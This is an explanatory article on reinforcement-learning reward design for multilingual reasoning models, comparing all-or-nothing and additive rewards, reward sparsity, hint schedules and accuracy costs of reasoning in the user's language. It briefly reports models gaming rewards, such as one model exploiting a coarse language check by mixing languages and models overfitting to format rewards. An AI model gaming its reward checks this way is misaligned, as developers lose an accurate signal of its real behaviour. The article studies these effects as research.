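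The break-even calculation doesn't fully predict which languages will fail. When Liu and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 40.6% of the Japanese questions right, almost always by reasoning in another language. With the bonus, it stayed in Japanese even though it scored 18 points lower. One possible reason is that this model began with a cold start, a short round of supervised training on example responses in the target languages. If it then rarely tried English on Japanese questions, GRPO had few English responses to reinforce. The training questions were also chosen to be hard, so the gap between languages may have been smaller on them than on the test.

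### The case for all-or-nothing

An all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing for passing only the easy checks. Writing two tags and a box is much easier than solving a competition problem, and under a sum the model gets points for it every time. The standard GRPO formula can make these points matter more than their size suggests. Suppose the model gives eight wrong English answers to a Korean question, four of them well formatted. Magistral's weights give those four 0.1 and the others 0, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into +1 and −1. Four correct and four wrong English answers, all well formatted, would also get +1 and −1, so formatting counts for as much in the first group as correctness does in the second.

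Mistral's own method largely avoids this because it subtracts only the group's mean reward before rescaling. At that point, the advantages are ±0.05 in the group that differs only in format and ±0.45 in the group that differs in correctness. *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Jais 3* also subtract only the mean.

Giving separate points for format can also discourage reasoning. Suppose a quick guess is always well formatted and is right 2% of the time, while a long attempt finishes within the token limit, and so is well formatted, 70% of the time and is right 10% of the time overall. If format and accuracy are worth 1 point each, the guess scores 1.02 on average and the long attempt only 0.80. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the guess scores 0.02 and the long attempt 0.10. The additive result again depends on the weights. With 0.1 for format and 0.9 for accuracy, the guess scores 0.118 and the long attempt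 0.16.

Dobler and colleagues at Apple trained nine models in 11 languages. In preliminary experiments on low-resource languages (those with little training text), they observed collapse or "overfitting to the format reward". They report that giving the format and language bonuses only for correct answers avoided both problems and made training robust across models and languages. This observation comes from early runs, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the arithmetic of adding up points, since a model that seldom finds the right answer would get most of its reward from format.

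Apple's experience supports making correctness a gate. It is weaker evidence on whether language has to be one, because a correct response in the wrong language still gets 1.5 of a possible 2 points under this design. The remaining half point was usually enough to get the right language. When Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the language of the prompt, the models used that language in 94.9% of responses for the languages they had trained on. The researchers ran this version only where the starting model already used the language in at least 2.5% of its traces.

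An all-or-nothing reward also avoids the need to tune weights. When points are added up, the right language earns a ninth as much as a correct answer in *Magistral*, a little under half as much in CURE-Med and just as much in *DeepSeek-R1*. A weight that works for one model and language may fail for another, as the Korean result shows, and finding a good one takes extra training runs. With only two possible rewards, their sizes don't matter in the standard formula, so 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as 2 and −1.5. The developer still has to choose settings within each check, such as how much of a trace must be in the target language.

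### What the model cannot learn from a zero

The main argument against an all-or-nothing reward is that it scores near misses as failures. Three pass-or-fail checks have eight possible combinations of results, and only one, passing all three, earns the reward. The other seven score the same, so a correct solution with a missing box gets no more than nonsense in the wrong language.

When one response in a group passes all three checks, training reinforces a response that is both correct and in Korean. Over many questions, the rewarded responses share those two features, so the model can still learn both. But training discourages correct English solutions as strongly as wrong answers, including some good mathematics. A sum would still credit the mathematics and penalise the language separately. The all-or-nothing reward also makes each check's mistakes more damaging, because a good response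 that the language detector misjudges loses its whole reward instead of a small bonus. And when almost no response passes every check, the model has very little to learn from.

Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, used partial credit to get past that last problem. An 8-billion-parameter model being trained to reason in Japanese earned no reward under strict rules, so the first stage of reinforcement learning added up separate rewards for think tags, a Japanese trace and a correct answer. The model learned the format but didn't answer consistently well, so Jinnai switched to a stricter reward that required the answer to be both boxed and correct. The reward fell below zero at the switch because responses accepted under the old rules now failed, then recovered as the model adapted.

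Starting with the additive reward and switching later makes sense, because partial credit is most useful while the model is still learning the easy requirements, and its drawbacks grow once the model has learned them. However, Jinnai didn't train a second model with the additive reward throughout, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the switch itself contributed.

Partial credit also makes more sense when the task has many parts. *Jais 3* uses it for Arabic grammatical analysis, where the model may have to analyse several words of a sentence and can get most of them right. An all-or-nothing reward would give no credit for those words if the model made a single mistake. A mathematics problem with one numerical answer has no such parts to score.

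Finer scores are not always more informative. R3S includes a translation step, in which a translated problem earns a reward if the model can still solve it. Liu and colleagues compared a simple 1-or-0 reward for this step with one that gave 0.5 to translations that made the problem noticeably harder to solve. The simple reward led to 47.4% average accuracy on MMATH and the graded one to 46.8%. They suggest that the graded reward was noisier because it depended on accuracy estimates from only a few responses. The difference is small, however, and concerns only the translation reward.

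Partial credit also cannot reinforce behaviour that never appears. Jinnai gave the same additive reward to Qwen-3-8B, which lacked the extra Japanese pretraining that the model in the main experiment had received. After 4,000 steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese. The count was still 6 after 15,000 steps, and those were responses to tasks that explicitly asked for Japanese. The model with the extra pretraining reached 100% within a few hundred steps.

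## What happens when almost no response passes all three?

Jinnai's second model never learned to reason in Japanese because it had almost no Japanese traces to reinforce. A more capable model can have much the same problem under an all-or-nothing reward. It may follow the format on one attempt, solve the problem on another and use the required language on a third, but receive no reward because no single attempt does all three. This problem is called reward sparsity. So few responses receive a reward that the model learns nothing from most groups.

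### How three pass rates multiply

Suppose a model follows the format in 90% of its responses, gets the right answer in 30% and writes in the required language in 10%. If the three results are independent, the chance that a response passes all three checks is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.7%.

GRPO can learn from a group only if some rollouts pass and others fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability that all G rollouts fail as (1 − p)^G and the probability that all pass as p^G, where p is the pass rate. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, subtract both from 1 to get the chance that a group carries a training signal:

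s = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts per group and a reward that checked only the answer, the pass rate would be 30% and 94% of groups would provide a training signal. Adding the format and language checks lowers the pass rate to 2.7% and the share of groups with a signal to about 20%, although the model is no worse at mathematics.

When p is small, s is roughly G × p, so doubling the number of responses per question nearly doubles the share of useful groups but takes twice the compute. Raising that share back to 94% this way would take about 104 responses per question instead of eight.

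The checks are unlikely to be independent in practice. If this model answers correctly only 15% of the time when it writes in the required language, the share of responses that pass all three checks falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.15, or 1.35%, and only about 10% of groups contain at least one such response.

### An untrained model in Arabic

Fan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMATH before training it. The model answered 20.3% of the Arabic problems correctly, but only 0.3% of its responses were both correct and in Arabic. If each response had a 0.3% chance of passing, whatever the question, about 2.4% of groups of eight responses (1 − 0.997⁸) would contain at least one pass.

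That figure is an upper bound because some questions are harder than others. Suppose the model passed 30% of the time on 1% of the questions and never on the rest, which still averages 0.3%. About 94% of the groups for those questions would contain a pass, but that is only 0.94% of all groups. Fewer groups are useful when passes cluster on easy questions, because several passes in one group still make only one useful group.

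The 0.3% is a rough estimate. Fan and colleagues ran each of the 374 Arabic problems four times, so it is based on fewer than 20 passing responses out of 1,496. The pass rate also depends heavily on the prompt. When they told the model to solve the problems in the target language, its joint score in Arabic rose to 18.0%. At that rate, up to 80% of groups could contain a pass. On the Arabic problems in *PolyMath*, the untrained model had a joint score of 12.1%, close to its accuracy of 12.5%. A developer should therefore measure the pass rate with the actual training prompt before trying anything more elaborate.

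Language instructions don't work on every model. Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to reason in the language of the question, but its average joint score on MMATH across French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai was 0.0%. Putting that language's word for "Okay" right after the opening think tag raised the score to 20.1%.

### Giving the model examples first

A cold start raises the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins. Fan and colleagues trained for one epoch on 300 examples in each of ten languages, which takes about a dozen updates with their batch size of 256. Skipping this stage reduced average performance by 3.0%. They attribute the benefit to better compliance with instructions about language and format. A model can learn to pass those two checks without getting better at mathematics.

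A much larger cold start can still leave the joint rate low. For their baselines, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 500,000 English examples and 50,000 in the five target languages. The resulting model averaged a joint score of 6.9% on MMATH, so at most about 44% of groups of eight responses would contain a pass under the same standard. Supervised training also caused severe repetition in Japanese, where the model answered only 7.7% of the problems correctly. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a similar problem in Qwen3-4B. Supervised training in six languages made the model use them more reliably but exposed looping, and reinforcement learning then helped it finish its responses again.

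### Filtering, resampling and partial credit

Developers can also discard the groups from which the model learns nothing, as Mistral does. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method called DAPO, which identifies groups whose rewards are all the same and samples replacements, so that every group in the training batch is useful. However, the model still has to generate the discarded groups. At the 2.4% rate, it would attempt about 42 questions, and write 336 responses, for each useful group.

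Filtering can also remove the languages that most need training. The untrained 7B model had a joint score of 28.2% in English, so about 93% of its English groups would contain a pass if all questions were equally hard. Starting from equal numbers of English and Arabic questions, the filtered batch would contain about 39 English groups for every Arabic one. A developer who wants a balanced batch has to fill each language's share separately, which means generating far more responses for some languages than for others.

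Xia and colleagues point out that filtering and reallocating rollouts make better use of existing signal but can't create any when the pass rate is effectively zero. Some methods instead try to learn from the failures. RL-ZVP, described in EP-GRPO's review, calculates advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token, even when all the rewards are equal. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists others that use the known answer to revise failed responses. It identifies exploration as the main difficulty, because a group of failures contains no successful response to reinforce.

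Partial credit gives such groups a signal, as it did in Jinnai's first stage, but most of the reward can go to wrong answers. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* measures this in a training run that began with an additive reward and later required correctness. During the additive phase, incorrect responses received between 44% and 82% of all the reward paid. Language quality rose to nearly 100% among the incorrect responses that earned some reward, while accuracy stayed low.

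### Apple's 2.5% rule

Dobler and colleagues avoided the worst cases by sampling each model before training and rewarding reasoning in the question's language only if at least 2.5% of the traces already used that language. The Qwen3 base models consistently met this threshold. SmolLM3-3B and most of the Qwen3 models that had already been through further training met it only in Chinese, though Qwen3-8B also met it in German and Russian.

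Each training batch contained 64 questions with eight rollouts per question, or 512 responses. At a rate of 2.5%, about 13 of these would use the target language. If 30% of those were correct, about four responses per batch would be both correct and in the target language, and only about 6% of questions would have such a response.

The rule shows where Apple's researchers considered training worthwhile, but they did not train models below the cut-off to test whether training stops working there. Their reward was also less strict than an all-or-nothing one, because a correct answer earned credit in any language.

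They handled question difficulty separately. Their program generates problems at adjustable levels and started each task at the lowest. It raised the level when the model got more than 70% of its last 32 attempts right and could lower it when the model got less than 10% right. They also removed tasks that a 14-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in eight attempts. Adjusting difficulty keeps some answers correct, but it can't produce responses in a language that the model never uses.

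### Hints from a worked solution

Fan and colleagues' method, LANG, puts part of a worked solution in the prompt as a hint. The solutions are DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for problems from the DeepMath-103K dataset. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to translate the problems and traces into the training languages, then checked and corrected the translations by hand. The hint for a Thai question is therefore in Thai, so it helps the model with both the mathematics and the language.

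The hint is always the beginning of the trace. Its length shrinks according to a cosine schedule:

share of the trace shown = ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the training step and T is the step at which the hints end. The prompt contains the whole trace at the start, 85% of it a quarter of the way to T, 50% halfway and 15% at three-quarters. The hint shrinks slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end.

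LANG can stop giving hints earlier in some languages than in others. Fan and colleagues divide the languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, according to how much text and data exist in them. At each step, the training program does the following for each language group:

1. It calculates the share of questions for which at least one of the eight rollouts has a positive advantage.
2. It averages this share with the previous smoothed value, giving each a weight of one half.
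3. It removes the hints once the smoothed share reaches a threshold, which was 0.4 in the best-performing setting.

A rollout has a positive advantage only if its group contains both passes and failures. The share of rollouts with a positive advantage can therefore be low because the questions are too hard or because the hints make them so easy that every rollout passes. A high share shows that the model is getting a useful signal with hints, but the model may still be unable to solve the questions without them.

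*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the same kind of hint but adjusts the length of the solution prefix for each problem, aiming for a chosen success rate. Problems that are already easy enough get no hint. Ordinary GRPO found a correct answer within 16 attempts for only about 35% of the paper's set of hard problems. LANG's schedule is simpler to run, but within a language group it gives the same share of the solution for easy and hard questions.

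### Why the hints have to go away

Before designing LANG, Fan and colleagues tested permanent hints by adapting QuestA, an earlier method that adds a fixed portion of a worked solution to each training prompt. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on the 7B model. The model trained with QuestA earned more reward during training but did worse on MMATH, where it had no hints. Its test responses were longer, but much of the extra text was repetition. Keeping LANG's full hints throughout training also reduced performance.

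Xia and colleagues explain mathematically why success with a hint may not carry over. For each correct response, they compare the probability that the model writes it with the hint and without it. The average logarithm of this ratio, ρ, measures how much the model relies on the hint. They prove that

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

where p is the pass rate without the hint and p_h is the pass rate with it. Suppose a hint raises the pass rate to 50%. If it typically makes the correct responses ten times as likely, the model must pass at least 5% of the time without it. If it makes them 10,000 times as likely, the guarantee falls to 0.005%, and training on those responses may do little for the original question.

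In their example, a problem requires factoring an expression. A hint to try factoring suggests a strategy the model might have found anyway, whereas a hint containing the factored expression does the key step for it. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints that produce a mix of passes and failures while keeping the first model's reliance on them low, and they reject hints that reveal the answer or key calculations. LANG instead starts with the whole solution in the prompt, so it depends on later stages of training to make the model work independently.

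### What LANG gained

On MMATH, the untrained 7B model had an average joint score of 6.0% across ten languages. GRPO with only accuracy and format rewards lowered it to 3.3%, because the model drifted into English. Adding a language reward raised it to 26.3%, and LANG reached 28.6%.

Most of the improvement came from rewarding responses in the right language, even though the untrained model almost never passed in several of the languages. One reason may be that training in some languages helps in others. Korean was not among the training languages, yet the language reward raised the joint score in Korean from 1.8% to 24.9%, evidently because the model had learned from other languages to answer in the language of the question. A language with very few rewarded responses can benefit in the same way.

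The 28.6% is about 9% higher than the 26.3%, much less than the 24.1% improvement that Fan and colleagues give as their main result. Their introduction describes the 24.1% as a gain over ordinary GRPO, but the results section describes it as a gain over GRPO with a language reward. The scores fit the second description. Averaging the relative gains for all four models gives 24.1%:

| Model | Untrained | Language reward | LANG | Gain over language reward |
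|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.6% | 16.8% | 17.7% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 26.3% | 28.6% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 6.5% | 11.5% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.0% | 38.6% | 40.6% | 5% |

Llama accounts for most of the average gain. Training it with the language reward made it worse than the untrained model, and LANG's 77% gain on Llama mostly makes up for that loss. LANG finished only one point above the untrained Llama. The average gain for the three Qwen models is about 6%, but several of the Qwen 3B model's joint scores in Thai are higher than the corresponding accuracy. This must be an error, because every response counted in the joint score has to be correct.

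The gains also vary by language. On the 7B model, LANG raised the Thai score from 23.6% to 28.5%, but the Chinese score fell from 24.7% to 22.5%. On *PolyMath*, the average rose from 13.9% to 15.6%, but hints helped little in Swahili, the model's weakest language, where the score rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%.

Fan and colleagues found that the cosine schedule did better than a linear or exponential one. Removing random pieces of the hint instead of shortening it from the end caused a sharp drop, probably because the remaining text no longer formed a coherent argument. Using GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher gave a joint score of 28.5%, almost the same as before.

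LANG may be less robust to translation quality than the paper claims. When the training data was prepared with NLLB, an open translation model, the joint score fell to 25.1%, below the 26.3% from the language reward without any hints.

Their explanation of the switch-off threshold doesn't fit the data either. They argue that a lower threshold, which removes hints sooner, favours high-resource languages at the expense of low-resource ones. The timing clearly mattered, but removing hints sooner hurt high-resource languages more. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 reduced the *PolyMath* score in high-resource languages from 25.1 to 17.8, while the score in low-resource languages fell only from 19.6 to 18.1.

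### Raising the language requirement gradually

Wang and colleagues leave the questions unchanged and make the language requirement easier at first. Their method, Progressive Code-Switching, lets the model mix English with the target language and then slowly reduces the English.

The cold start uses English reasoning traces in which a small translation model has translated 30% of the lines. Reinforcement learning then starts by requiring at least 10% of the steps in a trace to be in the target language. Every 40 updates, the training program checks what share of the correct, well-formatted responses meet the current requirement. If at least 90% do, it raises the requirement by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. Getting from 10% to 95% takes nine increases, so the requirement can't reach 95% before update 360 of the experiment's 600.

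The reward has four levels rather than being all-or-nothing. Responses that break the format or repeat themselves get 0, and other wrong answers get 0.1. Correct answers get 1, or 1.1 if they also meet the language requirement. A correct English solution therefore keeps most of its reward throughout training, and the language requirement can't by itself remove the learning signal. The same schedule could in principle control the language check in an all-or-nothing reward, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

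They compared their method with three others on MMATH and the mathematics part of MMLU-ProX, another multilingual test. The table gives average joint scores in the five target languages, with at least 90% of steps in the target language:

| Training method | 4B, MMATH | 4B, MMLU-ProX | 8B, MMATH | 8B, MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 bonus for the language of the whole response | 20.2% | 48.6% | 30.2% | 74.2% |
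| M-Thinker | 23.4% | 52.5% | 34.0% | 66.1% |
| Progressive Code-Switching | 32.3% | 71.0% | 37.1% | 77.1% |

The method's advantage was much larger on the smaller model. On MMLU-ProX, it led the simple bonus by 22 points on the smaller model and 3 on the larger one. The larger model may have been able to switch languages directly with less help. Wang and colleagues didn't test models above 8 billion parameters or allow training responses longer than 4,096 tokens, so their results don't show whether the gradual approach still helps in larger systems.

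Some of Progressive Code-Switching's advantage may come from training and testing the model on the same measure, the share of steps in the target language. The other methods label whole responses, a coarser check that M-Thinker's model exploited by mixing languages. But the measure doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the 4B model trained with Progressive Code-Switching also got 33.0% of the MMATH answers right when responses in any language counted, compared with 26.8% for the simple bonus. The cold starts differed too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the mixed-language examples from that of the rising requirement.

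A penalty for moving away from the starting model also becomes a problem when training is meant to change the language of nearly everything the model writes. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty slowed this change, so they replaced the reference copy with the current model whenever the two differed too much. Removing both the penalty and these resets led to a substantial drop in performance.

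Wang and colleagues tested the rising requirement by replacing it with a continuous reward. A correct answer earned 1 plus 0.1 times the share of steps in the target language. The model switched languages quickly, but its accuracy was lower than with the rising requirement at every point in training and only slightly better than with the simple bonus. Wang and colleagues think the continuous reward pushed the model to abandon English before it had learned to reason well in the target language.

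GRPO tends to magnify small differences in reward, which may have added to that pressure. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, four with 30% of their steps in Thai and four with 40%. The continuous reward gives the first four 1.03 and the other four 1.04, which the standard formula turns into advantages of −1 and +1. If the reward instead required 10% of steps to be in Thai, all eight would get 1.1 and the group would have no effect on training, so the model could keep using English until the requirement rose.

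## Does requiring the user's language make answers less accurate?

Requiring the user's language usually makes answers less accurate, but the measured losses range from almost nothing to more than 12 percentage points, partly because researchers have compared different things. Some add a language reward to training that would otherwise reward only correct answers. Others reward the language of the question in one run and English in another, or take a finished model and block one language while it writes. The loss also depends on how well the model already reasons in the language. Joint scores such as Fan and colleagues' can't show by themselves whether accuracy fell, because they count a correct English answer to a Thai question as a failure.

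### Small losses at DeepSeek and Mistral

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how DeepSeek tested its language reward. The company ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained on reasoning examples, with and without the reward for target-language words. It published the results as curves over about 5,000 steps, without exact figures. Accuracy on the AIME was comparable in the two runs, but the model trained with the language reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

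Li and colleagues cite this result as a sign that mixing languages may help a model reason. But their study is about mathematics, where DeepSeek found no clear loss. DeepSeek also tested the reward only on removing a small amount of mixing, not on moving a model's entire reasoning out of English. The language consistency axis in its chart runs only from 0.86 to 1.00, so the model seems to have kept most of its words in the target language even without the reward.

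Mistral reported that Magistral maintained its performance on reasoning tasks with the small language bonus, but it didn't publish a matching run without the bonus. Neither company's result provides much evidence about languages that a model knows poorly.

### A Ukrainian model that switched to English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a much larger loss. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into five languages and used GRPO to train small models on the translations, rewarding only correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B at first answered the Ukrainian problems mostly in Ukrainian, but between about steps 100 and 250 its reasoning switched to English and its accuracy jumped. The researchers call this drift into a model's dominant language "Cross-lingual Collapse".

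They then tried three ways of keeping the model in Ukrainian:

| Training | Accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K | Words in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Added 0.5 times the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Added 0.5 if at least half the words were Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discarded and resampled mostly English responses | 63.8% | 88.0% |

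Models that kept reasoning in Ukrainian scored 7 to 9 points lower than those that switched to English. They still improved, but only about half as much. None of these methods uses an all-or-nothing reward. The last comes closest, since a mostly English response can never earn a reward, but it replaces such responses instead of counting them as failures.

Training on correct answers alone doesn't always make a model switch languages. On Thai problems, the same Llama model gained 16.3 points while keeping 84.1% of its words in Thai, almost as much as it gained in Ukrainian by switching to English. Qwen2.5-1.5B instead stayed in Ukrainian and abandoned Thai. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models also kept reasoning in Greek through reinforcement learning with no language reward.

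Training on harder problems makes a model more likely to switch away from the user's language. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Korean GSM8K problems, 94.0% of the words in its GSM8K test answers were Korean. After they added a harder set of problems to the training data, the share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on a Korean version of MATH500, a test of 500 harder problems, rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Some of that improvement must come from practising harder mathematics. As a rough check, the researchers gave the model supervised training on Korean solutions. Adding the harder problems then raised its MATH500 score from 24.0% to 30.9%, and it continued to reason in Korean.

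The researchers also prevented the switch from Ukrainian to English without a language reward, by making the model pick improbable words less often during training. English responses then probably came up too rarely for GRPO to reinforce them. Depending on the setting, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower on GSM8K and 10 to 12 points lower on MATH500 than in the run that switched. Sampling this way limits every kind of exploration, including new ways of solving a problem, so the choice of language may not explain all of the drop in accuracy.

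### Apple's comparison

Dobler and colleagues at Apple made the broadest comparison. They trained pairs of models on the same questions for 500 steps, giving one model in each pair a bonus for reasoning in the language of the question and the other a bonus for reasoning in English. The comparison therefore measures the accuracy lost by using the user's language instead of English, which may differ from the loss caused by adding a language requirement to a model that would otherwise choose its own language.

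On questions in the training language, the English-reasoning models scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. This range covers only five of the nine models the study trained (three Qwen3 base models and two Gemma 3 models). Most of the target languages were too rare in the other four models' initial responses to meet Apple's 2.5% rule.

The average advantage over the five models was 2.8 points, excluding eight pairs in which one of the models didn't reason in the language it was supposed to. Including those pairs lowers the average to 2.4 points.

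These averages hide large differences between languages. The table shows results for one of the five models, gemma-3-4b-it. Each row gives the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points, when the researchers trained and tested it in the same language. The tests combine easy and hard mathematics with types of puzzle the model had not been trained on.

| Language of the questions | Rewarded for reasoning in that language | Rewarded for reasoning in English | Advantage of English |
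|---|---|---|---|
| French | +3.8 | +3.1 | −0.7 |
| Spanish | +1.2 | +2.7 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | +3.0 | +4.6 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | +6.3 | +8.0 | 1.7 |
| Russian | +1.7 | +3.6 | 1.9 |
| Thai | +1.5 | +4.3 | 2.8 |
| German | +1.9 | +4.8 | 2.9 |
| Telugu | +0.5 | +4.8 | 4.3 |
| Swahili | +0.3 | +7.6 | 7.3 |
| Bengali | −3.0 | +9.4 | 12.4 |

The requirement did not lower this model's accuracy in French, but in Bengali it turned a gain of 9.4 points into a loss of 3.0. Apple ran each setting only once, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. But Dobler and colleagues, averaging over models, also found that the advantage of English was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

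They also report a 6.6-point advantage for English after training in all 11 languages at once. This figure applies only to gemma-3-1b-it, the smallest of the nine models, on easy mathematics.

Results from the same small model help show whether reasoning in English itself produces the benefit, because in six of the ten non-English training languages, the bonus for English didn't get the model to reason in English. On German questions, for example, the share of its responses in English fell from 56.9% to 4.5% during training, even though correct English responses earned more. In the four languages where the bonus did work, the English-rewarded model finished about 5 points ahead of its counterpart, averaged over 11 test languages and tasks outside the training set. In the other six, its average lead was about 1 point. Results for those six ranged from 2.5 points behind to 4.4 ahead, so the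 evidence is noisy, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from actually reasoning in English.

### What happens in other languages

A model trained to reason in one language may not switch to the user's language. Dobler and colleagues trained models in a single language, with a reward for using it, and then tested them on questions in other languages. The models reasoned in their training language 51.0% of the time and in the question's language only 35.0% of the time. A model trained on Russian questions might therefore reason in Russian when asked a question in French. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently reasoned in the question's language, even when it wasn't one of the 11.

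Accuracy carried over between languages much better. With English reasoning, training on Spanish puzzles raised accuracy on the French versions by 24.6 points, only 1 point less than training on French. Swahili benefited less from other languages. Training on Swahili raised Swahili accuracy by 32.2 points, compared with 20.5 for training on Telugu and 17.3 for training on English. A developer who wants a model to work well in Swahili still needs Swahili training questions, even if the model reasons in English.

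Training a model to reason in one language can also lower its accuracy in another. After gemma-3-1b-it was trained to reason in Thai, its accuracy on easy mathematics in English fell by 16.2 points. It rose by 3.0 points when the model was trained on the same Thai questions but rewarded for reasoning in English.

The language requirement is not always the main cause of such losses. Even with a reward for English reasoning, the three Qwen3 models that had already been through post-training lost 12 to 16 points on hard mathematics in their training language, and more in other languages. Qwen3-8B, trained on German questions, lost an average of 12.7 points across all the test languages when the reward favoured English and 22.7 when it favoured German. Training on English questions mostly prevented these losses. Dobler and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and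 they think one might have reduced the losses, at the risk of limiting the gains.

### Blocking a language at test time

Li and colleagues forced an already trained model to use one language, which is a different experiment from training it to do so. They gave Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems to QwQ-32B-Preview, which often switches to English when it reasons about Chinese questions, and blocked every English token so that it had to continue in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points, or about 28 of the 500 problems, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

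On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, however, blocking English improved the results. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained such problems mostly in Chinese, and that switching to English hurt its performance. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help, hurt or make no difference. Using these predictions to control when the model switched raised accuracy by 2.92 points. Mixing languages can therefore be useful, but a model doesn't necessarily do it at the right moments.

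The 5.6-point loss shows how much this model relied on English after being free to use it throughout training. A model trained to reason only in Chinese could have learned other ways to express the same steps. Dobler and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that controlling the reasoning language reduced accuracy by up to double digits. A small amount of training made their models use the right language reliably but did not remove the loss. Apple's smaller average gap suggests that longer training helps, although the studies used different models and tests.

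In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) controlled the reasoning language through instructions instead of by blocking tokens. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct problems from MGSM, a translated sample of GSM8K, and either told it which language to reason in or let it choose. The model was more accurate on average in Chinese than in English, and it was often more accurate when it could choose than when it had to use English.

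Their method, polyGRPO, then uses this variety in training. It generates five responses to each question. Four follow an instruction to reason in a randomly chosen language, and the fifth can use any language. The reward covers accuracy and format but not language. The table compares this method with GRPO using only English responses. The low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

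| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MGSM, all languages | MGSM, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 48.8% |
| GRPO with English responses | 73.0% | 56.6% |
| polyGRPO | 75.9% | 58.7% |

polyGRPO didn't help everywhere. On the medium-difficulty problems in *PolyMath*, it scored lower than the original model in Bengali (22.4% against 25.6%) and Telugu (20.0% against 20.8%). With 125 problems per language, these differences amount to four problems and one. Swahili improved from 14.4% to 21.6%.

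The variety of languages disappeared during training. When free to choose, the original model answered Thai questions in Thai 40.8% of the time and otherwise in Chinese. After three passes through the training data, 99.7% of the responses were in English. Wu and colleagues believe that the early variety helped the model find better solutions before it settled on English. An all-or-nothing reward that includes language would prevent a model from learning this way, but the polyGRPO model reasons in English for Thai users.

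### Why the losses differ

Weaker skill in the target language is the best-supported explanation for the loss of accuracy. It fits the large gaps Apple found for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* supports it more directly. That paper tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained mostly on English text, on the same problems in English and Chinese. Before GRPO, the model solved 35.8% of them only in English and 46.4% in both languages. During GRPO on Chinese questions, it switched almost entirely to reasoning in English. Afterwards, it solved 9.9% only in English and 79.7% in both languages. The model already knew how to solve many of these problems but had to reason in English to do it. If this is the main cause, more text in the target language before reinforcement learning should reduce the loss.

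The usefulness of mixing languages may explain a smaller part of the accuracy loss. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview often switched languages for a single technical term. For instance, it wrote "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, where the usual Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous. A language check that tolerates a few foreign words would preserve this benefit. But the model also switched completely when it got stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem. Mixing also can't explain most of Apple's results, because the more accurate models in those results reasoned mainly in English.

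A fixed length limit could penalise languages that need more tokens to say the same thing. In the example above, "undefined" takes one token and either Chinese equivalent takes two. Apple limited responses to 16,384 tokens in both training and testing. A language that needed three times as many tokens as English could fit only as much reasoning into that limit as English fits into about 5,500 tokens. Dobler and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A test could compare how many responses reach the limit in each language, or raise the limit for some languages. The limit is unlikely to explain the Ukrainian loss on GSM8K, whose problems usually need only short solutions.

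Too little practice in the required language may also explain the lost accuracy. Models are trained on far more English than Swahili before reinforcement learning begins, and 500 steps may not make up for the difference. The smaller losses after sustained training support this idea, but more practice isn't always enough. Gemma's performance in Bengali got worse after training to reason in Bengali, and the smallest model in Liu and colleagues' study remained 18 points less accurate in Japanese when a bonus kept it in that language. A much longer training run would show whether the gap eventually closes.

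### What a user gains from a readable trace

Accuracy scores measure only whether the final answer is right. A user who can read the trace may notice that the model misunderstood the question, used the wrong figure or made an assumption that doesn't apply. Suppose a model is right 67% of the time when it reasons in English and 60% when it reasons in Swahili, which is about the gap in the table above. Out of 100 answers, a Swahili speaker who can't read English would receive 33 wrong ones with no way to check the reasoning. With Swahili reasoning, 40 answers would be wrong, but if the reader caught more than seven of them, fewer mistakes would go unnoticed. The reader might also reject some correct answers, so the break-even point would be somewhat higher than seven. None of these studies measured how often readers catch mistakes in either case.

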